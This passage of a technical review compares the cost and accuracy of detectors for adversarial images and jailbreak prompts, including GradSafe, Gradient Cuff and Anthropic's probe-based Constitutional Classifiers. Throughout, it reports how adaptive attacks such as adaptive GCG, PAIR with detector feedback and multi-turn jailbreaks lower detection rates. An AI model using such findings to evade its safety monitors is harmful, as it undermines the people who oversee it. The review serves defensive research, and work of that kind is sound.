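Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. One attack, aimed at a chosen false label, still succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. They argue that the defence is still useful because attacking 10,000 images took about 40 hours instead of one. That is roughly 14 seconds per image, which could discourage bulk attacks but would hardly stop someone who needs to alter a single image.

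### Stopping after the last few layers

*AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of the arithmetic of a full backward pass by going back only as far as a single layer. Its detector uses the local gradient, the derivative of the network's confidence in its predicted class with respect to that layer's activations. By default, the layer is near the end of an image classifier, just before the final fully connected layers. The backward pass covers only the layers after it, so the total arithmetic stays close to F.

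A small neural network then classifies the local gradient as ordinary or suspicious. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues trained this network on 10 ordinary images and 200 images degraded with random noise until the image classifier got them wrong. Unlike GraN, it needs no adversarial examples for training. Across seven attacks and three classifiers, its AUC was between 0.969 and 0.998.

They also estimated the time that several detectors take per CIFAR-10 image with the same classifier.

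| Detector | What it examines | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| ANR | Whether the answer changes after noise reduction | 0.05 |
| AdvCheck | Gradient at one late layer | 0.35 |
| LID | Distances to neighbours at each layer | 1.35 |
| NIC | Activations of every neuron | 102 |
| ML-LOO | Contribution of each input feature | 225 |
| NNIF | Influence of individual training examples | 695 |

This is some of the best evidence that gradients can require little computation compared with rival methods. The one faster detector, ANR, had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.91 in the same tests. But the times depend heavily on the software. A modern graphics card can classify an image this small in milliseconds, so arithmetic cannot account for most of AdvCheck's 0.35 seconds. Better programming probably wouldn't eliminate the differences of several hundredfold, but it might eliminate the fourfold lead over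 LID.

It is less clear which gradient AdvCheck measures. Chen and colleagues define confidence as the class score before its conversion into a probability. In a standard residual network, one of the types they tested, only one linear layer follows the chosen layer, so the derivative of the score is a fixed row of weights, identical for every image with the same label. That derivative could not separate attacked images from ordinary ones, yet they measured gradients up to a thousand times larger for attacked images. They most likely differentiated the probability, which barely changes when the network is almost certain. In a standard residual network, a designer could calculate this derivative from the output probabilities and the last layer's weights, without running a backward pass.

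AdvCheck caught at least 96% of PGD examples, whereas Li and colleagues' gradient network did about as well as chance against PGD. The difference may arise because the software that Chen and colleagues used for most of their attacks can stop as soon as the label changes, which would leave the examples close to the decision boundary.

Chen and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that fools the classifier while keeping the local gradient near its original value. On ImageNet, AdvCheck caught 94% of these examples when the attack put little weight on preserving the gradient and 82% when it put more. They ran the attack for only ten rounds and did not test heavier weights, so a stronger attack could probably lower the detection rate further.

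### Comparing directions instead of sizes

The direction of a gradient may also reveal an attack. In *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2020) apply one small step of the fast gradient sign method to each of three images and record how the network's late activations shift. The images are the input, a copy of it with slight random noise, and the most similar ordinary image of the predicted class in a reference collection. The three shifts point in similar directions when the input is ordinary but tend to diverge when it is adversarial, because an adversarial input really belongs to another class and lies in an unusual place within the predicted one.

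Wu and colleagues repeat the comparison for the network's four most likely classes and use a trained classifier to classify the resulting angles. Each of the three images needs one forward pass, four backward passes that share its stored activations, and four more forward passes to compute the results of the steps. These nine passes per image add up to about 27F, plus the search for a similar image. Wu and colleagues call the method efficient because it uses a single noisy copy, while some earlier detectors use many.

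The direction-based detector's mean AUC over five attacks was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, two detectors that compare activations with reference images scored between 0.56 and 0.82. They had 10,000 reference images, about ten for each of the 1,000 classes. The direction-based detector needs only one similar image, which is an advantage when reference data is scarce.

Using one class instead of four cuts the total computation to about 9F and keeps much of this accuracy. Against the fast gradient sign method, the AUC fell only from 0.995 to 0.982 on ImageNet, though it fell from 0.998 to 0.941 on CIFAR-10.

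An attacker who knows about the detector can undo most of the advantage. When Wu and colleagues used PGD to both fool the classifier and align the directions, the AUC on ImageNet fell to between 0.62 and 0.64, not far above chance. The second goal also made the attack harder, and PGD fooled the classifier in only 54–60% of attempts.

### Counting the steps to a different label

The most computationally demanding of these detectors runs an attack on every input. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) based it on two properties of ordinary images that an attacker struggles to imitate at the same time.

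One property is resistance to random noise. The detector adds noise to the input and flags it if the class probabilities change too much. An adversarial example just across the decision boundary lies in a small region of the wrong class, so noise easily moves it out of that region.

The other property is closeness to a decision boundary. The detector runs PGD on the input and counts the gradient steps until the label changes, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class. It flags the input if either count is too high.

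The earlier linear example shows how ordinary images can resist random noise and still lie close to a boundary. With 3,072 inputs, coordinated changes moved the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same strength. That ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 390 for a 224-by-224 colour image. A few steps in the right direction can therefore cross a boundary that random noise almost never reaches.

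An attacker has difficulty passing both tests. Noise can expose an adversarial example near the boundary of the wrong class, but moving the example deeper into that class to resist noise increases the number of steps needed to leave it, which makes the other test more likely to catch it. Yu and colleagues observed this trade-off on ImageNet with a version of PGD that tried to pass both tests. They set each test to a false positive rate of 20%. When the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, was 0.01, the noise test caught 59% of the examples and the step count towards a chosen class caught 21%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the noise test caught 7% and the step count caught 72%.

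Yu and colleagues reported that their combined tests detected at least 49% of adversarial images on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate, against attackers who knew how the detector worked. The attackers could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, which is often visible. Under the same conditions, a gradient-free detector that compares the network's outputs on simplified copies of the image caught fewer than 1%.

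A detection rate of 49% was an advance, but the detector is hard to use in practice. In the earlier example of a service with a million inputs a day, 100 of them adversarial, it would catch about 49 attacks and raise 200,000 false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate was 37%. CIFAR-10's smaller images lie farther from decision boundaries, and the classifier tolerated less noise. Yu and colleagues therefore advise using the detector only where ordinary images lie close to decision boundaries and the classifier tolerates noise.

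Their timings, in seconds per ImageNet image, show where the computation goes.

| Test | Ordinary image | PGD example | Carlini–Wagner example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.074 | 0.091 | 0.107 |
| Steps to a chosen class | 0.403 | 1.057 | 3.46 |
| Steps to any other class | 4.512 | 0.138 | 0.241 |
| Total | 4.99 | 1.29 | 3.81 |

An ordinary image takes about 5 seconds to check, and one test accounts for 90% of that time. Some ordinary images need many steps before their label changes, so the test's step limit has to be high to keep false alarms down. The detector could save time by stopping when an input fails a test, but ordinary images normally go through every test. If each graphics card checked one image at a time, the service would need about 58 cards running around the clock to check its million daily images.

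The slowest test was also the least useful against the attacks in the main ImageNet experiment, where it caught between 0.1% and 15% of examples on its own. Yu and colleagues keep it for attacks that accept any false label rather than a particular one. They acknowledge that it may take too much computation to be practical. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, including Yu and colleagues' defence, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

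Other detectors attack the input again but interpret the result the opposite way. *Attack as Defense* (2021) also counts attack steps, but treats an input as suspicious when its label changes after only a few. This rule suits attacks that stop at the boundary, while Yu and colleagues' rule suits attacks that go far beyond it. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) traces the general idea to earlier work that measured how far the second attack had to move the input.

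### How recent work uses exact gradients

All these detectors date from 2019 to 2023, and their designers tested them on image classifiers far smaller than current language models. Work from 2025 and 2026 still computes exact gradients, but tends to do so for fewer layers or inputs. GradID, for example, uses only the last layer or the last few, and Razmjoo and colleagues report that this barely affects how well it separates attacked images from ordinary ones.

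GradSafe looks for prompts that try to get around a language model's safety training, and it needs one backward pass per text. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to conversations and measured an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic, but 0.76 when they came from real users. Several of the image studies may have a similar weakness, because their ordinary inputs are only correctly classified test images. A working service also receives blurred, unusual and ambiguous images, which can have large gradients without any attack.

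Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, compute exact gradients repeatedly, but only on inputs that another detector has already flagged. They aim to recover the correct label, because a self-driving car has to identify an altered stop sign, not just reject it, in order to stop. The method takes gradient steps that lower the network's confidence in the current label until the label changes, then treats the new label as the original one. This works best when the attack stopped just across the boundary from the correct class. It is less reliable when the example lies far from the boundary, or when the attacker chose a false label to which the network had assigned a low probability.

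Computing gradients only for flagged inputs considerably reduces the average computation. A ten-step recovery takes about 20F per flagged input. If the detector flags 5% of traffic, this averages about F per input across all traffic, although recovery still delays each flagged input by all ten steps.

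## The case for approximating the gradient

An exact gradient contains far more numbers than most detectors keep. GraN computes a derivative for every weight and keeps one sum per layer. A detector that measures the size of an input gradient reduces 150,528 numbers to one. If a detector keeps so few numbers, a rougher calculation might give nearly the same score with less arithmetic, less memory or no backward pass.

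Designers have tried keeping the gradient for only some of the weights, estimating it from changes in the output, and replacing a quantity that takes a lot of computation with a simpler one that behaves similarly.

### The last layer's gradient comes with the forward pass

Most classifiers end with a layer that multiplies a list of activations, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to produce one score per class. The network then converts the scores into probabilities, p. For label y, the loss is −log p_y, and its derivative with respect to the scores is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 for the label's class and 0 for every other class. This is the "probabilities minus label" of the small example network. The gradient for a layer's weights is the signal arriving from above multiplied by the layer's input, so the gradient for W is

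(p − e_y)hᵀ.

Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), predicts the first class, and has last activations h = (1, 2, 2). Then p − e_y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the gradient has nine entries.

| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (−0.3) | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Class 2 (0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Class 3 (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

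The absolute values add up to 3, which is the gradient's L1 norm. A detector can compute this norm without building the table by multiplying the L1 norms of the two lists, which gives 0.6 × 5 = 3. For any number of classes, the norm is 2(1 − p_y) times the L1 norm of h. It depends only on the probability the network assigns to the label and the size of the activations, both of which the forward pass has already computed.

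A detector that uses only this gradient therefore needs no backward pass, so it can run on a forward-only system that makes the last activations available. For the same reason, the gradient contains no information beyond p, h and the choice of label.

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) uses such gradients to find out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Its method, GradNorm, computes the loss against a label that gives every class the same probability. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, the last layer's gradient took the least computation and gave the highest AUC, 0.863, compared with 0.811 for the gradient of all the weights and 0.764 for that of the first block of layers.

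GradNorm's score is also the product of two factors, the L1 norm of h and the total distance between p and equal probabilities. Huang and colleagues found that the product separates inputs better than either factor alone. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result on small images. Averaged over six pairs of datasets, the AUC was 0.892 for GradNorm with all layers, 0.906 with the last layer, and 0.935 for the probability factor alone. The scores varied more between dataset pairs than between methods, so the ranking is uncertain, but the experiment gives no sign that the backward pass helped.

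Neither paper tested adversarial examples, and an attacker can influence these scores by making the network more confident in a false label.

### GradID: the dimension of a set of gradients

GradID also uses last-layer gradients, but measures their intrinsic dimension instead of their size. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. For example, points along a bent wire have three coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of one. Razmjoo and colleagues expected adversarial examples to produce gradients of lower intrinsic dimension, on the theory that a steep loss surface forces the gradients into fewer directions.

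One of their two estimators compares the distance r₁ from a point to its nearest neighbour with the distance r₂ to its second nearest:

dimension ≈ 1 / ln(r₂ / r₁).

Distances of 1 and 1.5 give an estimate of about 2.5, while distances of 1 and 1.1 give about 10.5. The second estimate is higher because neighbours tend to be at more similar distances when points can spread out in many directions. The other estimator does a similar calculation with ten neighbours.

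To check a single image, GradID estimates the dimension of a reference set of gradients from ordinary images. It then adds the new image's gradient and estimates the dimension again. If the result falls outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for ordinary images, GradID flags the new image.

On CIFAR-10, GradID detected between 92.7% and 100% of the examples from five attacks, while the best of the other detectors detected between 77.9% and 86.9%. On COCO, which contains more complex photographs, GradID detected between 85.4% and 95.3%. These attacks were not designed to evade it, and Razmjoo and colleagues name adaptive attacks as future work.

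By construction, the percentile rule places about 20% of ordinary images outside the range, and these raise false alarms. The paper reports no false positive rates alongside its detection rates and takes the results for competing detectors from earlier work, so it may be comparing detectors at different false positive rates.

GradID's apparent reliance on true labels for single images is a more serious problem, and the last-layer formula shows how much those labels could help detection. Suppose an attacked image leaves 1% of the probability on its true class, while an ordinary image has 99% there. With true labels, the L1 norms of their gradients are 1.98 and 0.02 times that of h. If the activations are of similar size, the attacked image's gradient is about 99 times as large. With predicted labels and 99% confidence in both predictions, the two gradients would be about equally large. GradID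 measures dimension, but it uses distances that depend on gradient size, so its results need repeating with predicted labels.

True labels are easier to justify in GradID's other mode, which checks batches. In federated learning, several clients train a shared model on their own labelled data and send gradients to a server. Razmjoo and colleagues simulated five clients, four of which used attacked images. On photographs of house numbers, they identified the attackers with more than 95% accuracy by comparing the dimension of each client's gradients with that of a trusted set. The clients' data already includes labels, although a dishonest client could falsify those too.

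Most of GradID's extra work comes after computing the gradient, when it measures distances to the reference set. The CIFAR-10 classifier has 512 activations before its ten outputs, so each last-layer gradient has 5,120 entries. A program can calculate the distance between two gradients from inner products, without handling every entry. If a = p − e_y and h is the vector of activations, the inner product of two last-layer gradients is (a·a′)(h·h′), which takes 523 multiplications.

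### What stopping early cannot recover

A backward pass that covers only the last few layers gives exact gradients for the weights in those layers. In Grad Detect, stopping after five layers cut the total time by about a quarter. But a pass that stops early cannot give the input gradient, because the chain rule reaches the input last. In a network with 100 layers, a pass that stops after ten computes the derivatives with respect to the activations at layer 90, but the input gradient also depends on how the first 90 layers map the input to those activations.

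The small example network shows how much the last-layer gradient can leave out. Its first hidden unit computes x₁ + 2x₂, which is 2 for the input (1, 0.5). If the unit computed 100x₁ − 196x₂ instead, the result would still be 2, so the probabilities, the loss and the last-layer gradient would stay the same. But the input gradient would change from (−0.12, −0.24) to about (−12, 23), roughly a hundred times as large. Changing each input by 0.01 could then wipe out class A's lead, whereas in the original network it would change A's score by at most 0.03.

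Last-layer gradients can reveal an uncertain prediction, but they miss steepness that comes from earlier layers. That steepness is part of why small changes to the input are so effective. A detector that needs a map of sensitive pixels, such as the one by Li and colleagues, has to run the full backward pass or estimate its result another way.

### GradSafe: keeping the weights that matter

A designer can also choose weights from anywhere in the network, based on how useful their gradients are. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does this to detect jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a language model comply with requests it was safety-trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a short string to a request, much like an adversarial change to an image, while others rewrite it completely.

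GradSafe pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the loss of that reply. The idea is that making the model more likely to comply with any harmful request would require similar changes to certain weights. To find those weights, Xie and colleagues used only two unsafe and two safe prompts:

1. Compute the gradient for every weight matrix, once for each prompt.
2. Cut each matrix into its rows and its columns. For Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, this gives 2,498,560 slices.
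3. For each slice, average the gradients from the unsafe prompts to get a reference.
4. Measure how closely each prompt's gradient matches the reference in direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.
5. Keep the slices whose average similarity is more than 1 higher for the unsafe prompts than for the safe ones.

About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns passed, roughly 200,000 slices in total. For a new prompt, GradSafe averages the similarity to the reference over these slices and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

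Xie and colleagues compared this with Llama Guard, a version of the same 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples to classify unsafe text. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users, and XSTest contains both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous. In the table, precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that a detector flags. The area under the precision–recall curve combines the two over all thresholds.

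| Measure | ToxicChat: GradSafe | ToxicChat: Llama Guard | XSTest: GradSafe | XSTest: Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.755 | 0.635 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| Precision | 0.753 | 0.744 | 0.856 | 0.813 |
| Recall | 0.667 | 0.396 | 0.950 | 0.825 |

On ToxicChat, GradSafe caught 67% of the unsafe prompts and Llama Guard caught 40%, at almost the same precision. GradSafe used only four example prompts, while Llama Guard was trained on 10,000 examples.

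Much of this result comes from choosing slices. When Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients instead, the area under the curve on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633, about the same as Llama Guard's. Most weights have little to do with safety, and their gradients add noise to the comparison, so detection is more accurate with the selected slices than with the full gradient.

GradSafe's signal depends on the model and on the reply. On XSTest, the area under the curve fell from 0.936 to 0.574 with a version of Llama-2 that had no safety training, and to 0.687 when the reply was the neutral word "I" instead of "Sure". The refusal "I'm sorry" worked nearly as well as "Sure", at 0.914. GradSafe therefore relies on how safety training changed the model's weights, so an operator can't expect it to protect a model without that training.

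Keeping only 8% of the slices saves much less than 92% of the computation. If even one useful slice is in an early layer, the backward signal has to travel through nearly the whole network, which takes about F. Only the arithmetic for the weight gradients, another F, can shrink, so the total for prompt and reply is between 2F and 3F. Ordinary software also computes the gradient of a whole matrix before a program can pick out its rows. The savings are clearer in storing the references and comparing gradients with them.

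In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the time and memory that guards add to a model with 8 billion parameters, which took 0.86 seconds without a guard. GradSafe added 3.23 seconds and 50.6 gigabytes, compared with 0.71 seconds and 22.2 gigabytes for Llama Guard. One gradient for 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so the software probably held much more in memory than the useful slices of the gradient. Each graphics card in the test had 48 gigabytes, less than the memory GradSafe added.

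GradSafe also did worse at detection in these tests. On average over six kinds of jailbreak, it let through 63% of the prompts, compared with 70% for Llama Guard. It stopped 95% of the prompts from one automated attack but less than 1% of those from an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Zhang and colleagues may have tuned GradSafe less carefully than their own competing method, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain such large differences between attacks.

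### Estimating steepness from outputs

Sometimes a detector can run the network forward but not backward. It can still find the slope in one direction by moving the input a small distance μ along a list of random numbers, u, and measuring the change in the output:

slope along u ≈ (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ.

This slope is a directional derivative, equal to the inner product of the gradient and u. If each element of u comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance equal to the gradient's squared size, ‖∇f‖². Averaging the squared slope over many random directions therefore estimates ‖∇f‖².

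Under the same distribution, each squared slope divided by ‖∇f‖² has mean 1 and variance 2. Averaging k independent squared slopes reduces the variance to 2/k, so the typical relative error is √(2/k). An error of 10% requires k = 2/0.1² = 200 directions. The relative error in ‖∇f‖ is about half as large, because taking a square root halves small relative errors.

| Random directions | Forward passes | Error in squared size | Error in size |
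|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 45% | 22% |
| 50 | 51 | 20% | 10% |
| 200 | 201 | 10% | 5% |

The number of random directions needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A 224-by-224 colour image and a tiny picture of a digit both need 200 directions for 10% accuracy. Changing one input at a time would take 150,529 passes on the larger image. The passes in random directions are also independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel and add little delay.

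The estimate is accurate only for the gradient's size. A program can estimate the gradient itself by multiplying each random direction by its slope and averaging the results, but the relative error is about √(n/k) for n inputs and k directions. For 150,528 inputs and 200 directions, the error is about 27 times as large as the gradient, which is too large for a detector that depends on identifying which pixels matter.

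If the step size μ is too small, rounding can hide the change in the output, and if it is too large, the estimate reflects the shape of the function some distance from the input. On a network that rounds its activations to a few levels, where the exact derivative is of no use, a moderate μ can be an advantage because the estimate then measures how the deployed network responds to a change that an attacker might make.

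An operator who can run a backward pass has little reason to estimate the gradient's size from random directions. Computing the exact input gradient brings the total to about 2F, while estimating only its size to within 10% takes 51F. Ten directions take 11F and might be enough if attacked inputs have gradients ten times as large as ordinary ones, but the exact value would still need less arithmetic. Random directions are useful for systems without a backward pass and for functions with no usable derivative.

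### Gradient Cuff: 110 answers to check one prompt

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) defines a prompt's refusal loss as the probability that a language model won't refuse it. To estimate this, the method samples ten answers from the model and counts how many contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Choosing words at random and searching for phrases have no useful derivatives, so no backward pass can give an exact gradient.

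The detector first generates ten answers to the prompt and rejects it if more than half are refusals. If the prompt passes, the detector adds the same small random vector to the numerical representation of every token and generates ten more answers, repeating this for ten different vectors. It estimates the gradient of the refusal loss from the resulting changes in the loss, and flags the prompt if the gradient is too large. Both stages together take 10 × (1 + 10) = 110 answers. The threshold for the gradient is chosen using harmless prompts, with a target false positive rate of 5% in the main experiments.

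Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak on two models with 7 billion parameters. The refusal rates below include refusals by the model itself.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, stage one only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-2, both stages | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna, stage one only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna, both stages | 74.3% | 3.4% |

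The gradient stage made a bigger difference on Vicuna, which has weaker safety training. Estimating the gradient worked better than SmoothLLM, a defence that also generates 110 answers but changes characters in the prompt at random. SmoothLLM led to refusal rates of 76.3% on Llama-2 and 41.3% on Vicuna.

The estimate is very rough, though. Ten answers can only show changes in steps of 0.1, and the detector divides each change by the step size, 0.02, so one answer changing by chance alters a slope by 5. When Hu and colleagues raised the total from 10 to 40 answers, the refusal rate rose by 13.7 percentage points if the extra answers were used to test more directions, but by only 2.6 if they were taken at the same points.

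For strong jailbreaks, the detector finds that a slight disturbance stops the jailbreak from working, which is also what noise-based detectors look for, rather than measuring a real slope. The refusal loss can change by at most 1, so no slope can exceed 50. Each random vector has 4,096 elements and a length of about 64, which limits the average over ten directions to about 50 × 64 / √10, or 1,012. On Llama-2, the median and 75th percentile of the reported gradient sizes were both 1,013 for GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt. At least half of these prompts therefore seem to have reached the limit, which means the model complied in all ten answers to the original and refused in all ten after every random change.

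Attackers who knew about the detector had mixed success. An adaptive version of GCG searched for strings that still worked after random changes. On Vicuna, this lowered the median gradient size from 876 to 636, still far above the threshold of 131, and the refusal rate barely changed. Feedback from the detector helped PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, lower the refusal rate on Vicuna from 69% to 36%.

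Generating answers takes far longer than reading a prompt, so the running time depends mostly on the number of answers. Llama-2 took 0.42 seconds per prompt without the detector, and 11.2 times as long with all 110 answers generated as one batch. A prompt that the detector rejects at stage one takes 0.97 seconds, or 2.3 times as long as without the detector. Early rejection saves little time on ordinary traffic, because a harmless prompt normally has to pass both stages before the user gets an answer.

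Batching also takes memory. On Vicuna, it raised peak memory use from 26 to 42 gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues measured an increase of only 1.8 gigabytes for Gradient Cuff, but a delay of 39.8 seconds. They used different hardware and a different model, but the small increase and long delay suggest that they generated the answers in small batches. In their tests, Gradient Cuff let through 8% of jailbreak prompts, far fewer than GradSafe did, but it also rejected many harmless prompts.

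Gradient Cuff runs no backward pass, but it needs access to the model's internal representation of the text. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, therefore classes it with GradSafe as unsuitable for models that an operator can reach only through an online interface. An operator with access to the internal representation could usually run a backward pass too, if the detector measured something differentiable. GradSafe uses a backward pass to measure how the model's weights affect the probability of "Sure", which takes a small fraction of Gradient Cuff's computation. However, it relies on one word as a stand-in for the model's behaviour, while Gradient Cuff tests what the model actually writes.

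### Gradient Similarity: leaving out the curvature

Some detectors use quantities so demanding that an ordinary gradient is itself the approximation. An influence function estimates how the loss on a new input would change if a particular training example had counted slightly more during training. If g is the parameter gradient for the new input and g* the one for the training example, the influence is

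−gᵀH⁻¹g*.

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to every pair of weights. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Software can approximate the product H⁻¹g* without storing the table, but this takes many passes through the network. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a detector based on influence took 695 seconds per image.

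*Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) leaves out H⁻¹ and uses the inner product of the two gradients. This is proportional to the influence if the loss curves equally in every direction that matters, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a network has two weights, with a curvature of 1 for the first and 100 for the second, and the new input's gradient is (1, 2). Training examples with gradients (2, 1) and (0, 2) both have a gradient similarity of 4, but the sizes of their influences are 2.02 and 0.04.

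Dhaliwal and Shintre checked the simplification on 1,000 training images of handwritten digits. Multiplying by H⁻¹ barely changed the direction of the gradients, with cosine similarities of at least 0.999, and made all of them about 100 times shorter. This supports the simplification, but the match is suspiciously good because a trained network's curvature usually differs greatly between directions. Programs that approximate H⁻¹ often add a constant to the curvature to keep the calculation stable, and a large enough constant would produce the same pattern in any network. Dhaliwal and Shintre write that they don't know the cause.

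The simpler quantity can be useful for detection whether or not it matches influence. The detector computes the cosine similarity between the input's gradient and those of a fixed set of training examples, then passes the similarities to a logistic regression. An ordinary image's gradient usually points in nearly the same direction as at least one of the training gradients, while an adversarial image's gradient tends not to align as closely with any of them. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, the AUC was at least 0.99 on the digits and on CIFAR2, a set of photographs from two of CIFAR-10's classes.

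The direction of the gradient can help detect adversarial examples when its size does not. One attack keeps altering an image after its label has changed, and on CIFAR2 only 2% of the attack's examples had a larger gradient than the original image. However, for 64% of the attack's examples, the gradient's direction matched that of the closest training example less well than before the attack.

Attackers who knew the detector could aim for a small gradient that matched a training example. A version of the detector with fixed thresholds still reached an AUC between 0.87 and 0.96 on the digits, and the attacks had to change the images more. On CIFAR2, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.59, close to guessing. Dhaliwal and Shintre suggest that limited computing resources left them with too few training examples for comparison, and that photographs vary more than digits.

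Storage limits the method on larger networks. Computing the input's parameter gradient brings the total to about 3F, but the detector must also store one gradient for every training example it uses. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 gradients would take 14 terabytes at two bytes per entry.

Using only the last layer removes most of this burden. A program can compare two last-layer gradients with the formula (a·a′)(h·h′), which needs only the probabilities, labels and activations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 activations, a reference for one predicted token takes about 72 kilobytes, so 1,000 references take about 72 megabytes. The detector would then compare activations and probabilities with those of stored examples, without computing a gradient.

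## The case for detecting without gradients

If activations can replace a last-layer gradient, a designer can leave gradients out altogether. A network already computes activations in every layer when it produces an output, and a detector can score these directly.

The case for detecting without gradients is strongest on systems that cannot run a backward pass. The network already computes the activations, so the detector only adds a scoring step, which is an ordinary forward operation. Engineers can compile a small scoring layer into the network on a camera or phone chip with the same tools that compiled the rest. Rounded activations are not a problem because the detector does not need to differentiate them. The detector can also score an early layer while later layers are still running. Designers usually need gradients to train such a detector, but only before the system goes into service.

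### What a linear probe adds to a forward pass

The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe, a linear classifier applied to a network's activations. With activations (1, 2, 2) and learned weights (0.5, −1, 1), the weighted sum is 0.5, which converts to a 62% probability that the input is adversarial.

For a layer with d activations, this takes about 2d operations per token: one multiplication and one addition for each activation. A language model with N parameters takes about 2N. With d = 4,096 and N = 8 billion, the counts are

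- probe: 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 operations per token
- model: 2 × 8,000,000,000 = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token.

The probe adds about one part in two million. Computing an input gradient would add roughly another 1.6 × 10¹⁰.

Probing every layer still adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count 377,000 operations per token for a probe that uses all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

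A probe can only find what a weighted sum of activations reveals, and it needs labelled examples to learn the weights. On language models, designers mostly train probes to detect harmful content rather than signs that someone has tampered with the input. Such a probe can catch a disguised request if the model's activations still reflect what the request is about. But there is little reason to expect a probe trained on requests about chemical weapons to react to an attack with a different aim.

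### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a linear probe to help block jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores the conversation token by token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

This complicates training, because the labels describe whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same harmless sentences but only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss by the exponential of its score. A token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can score the shared beginning as harmless with almost no penalty. They also average scores over 16 tokens during training, which stops a single odd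 token from triggering an alarm. In use, they replace this with a running average, which requires storing only one number.

On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's defences, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The probe worked best when it used activations from every layer. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which would matter if the probe alone decided which answers to block.

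The deployed system is therefore a cascade. A probe that takes little compute scores every input and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, which takes more. For those conversations, the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. Combining the two works better than using either alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than another language-model classifier's scores did, so the probe and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes.

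They compared four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Added compute (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading whole conversations | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
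| Smaller classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that detection takes about 1% of the compute used to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The saving is large because the probe uses almost no compute and the language-model classifier runs on only one conversation in 18.

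The gain in robustness is less certain. At the rate found for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would reveal an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding one is not clearly an improvement. Even at the previous system's rate, the expected number is 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none is about 12%. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards for finding attacks changed between tests. The results do support the conclusion that replacing the first language-model classifier with a probe cut the added compute to an eighth without an obvious loss of protection.

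Google's experience with probes also supports detecting without gradients. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes made fewer errors than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of cases to a language model lowered the error rate further, though the error bars were wide.

### Reading activations on a busy service

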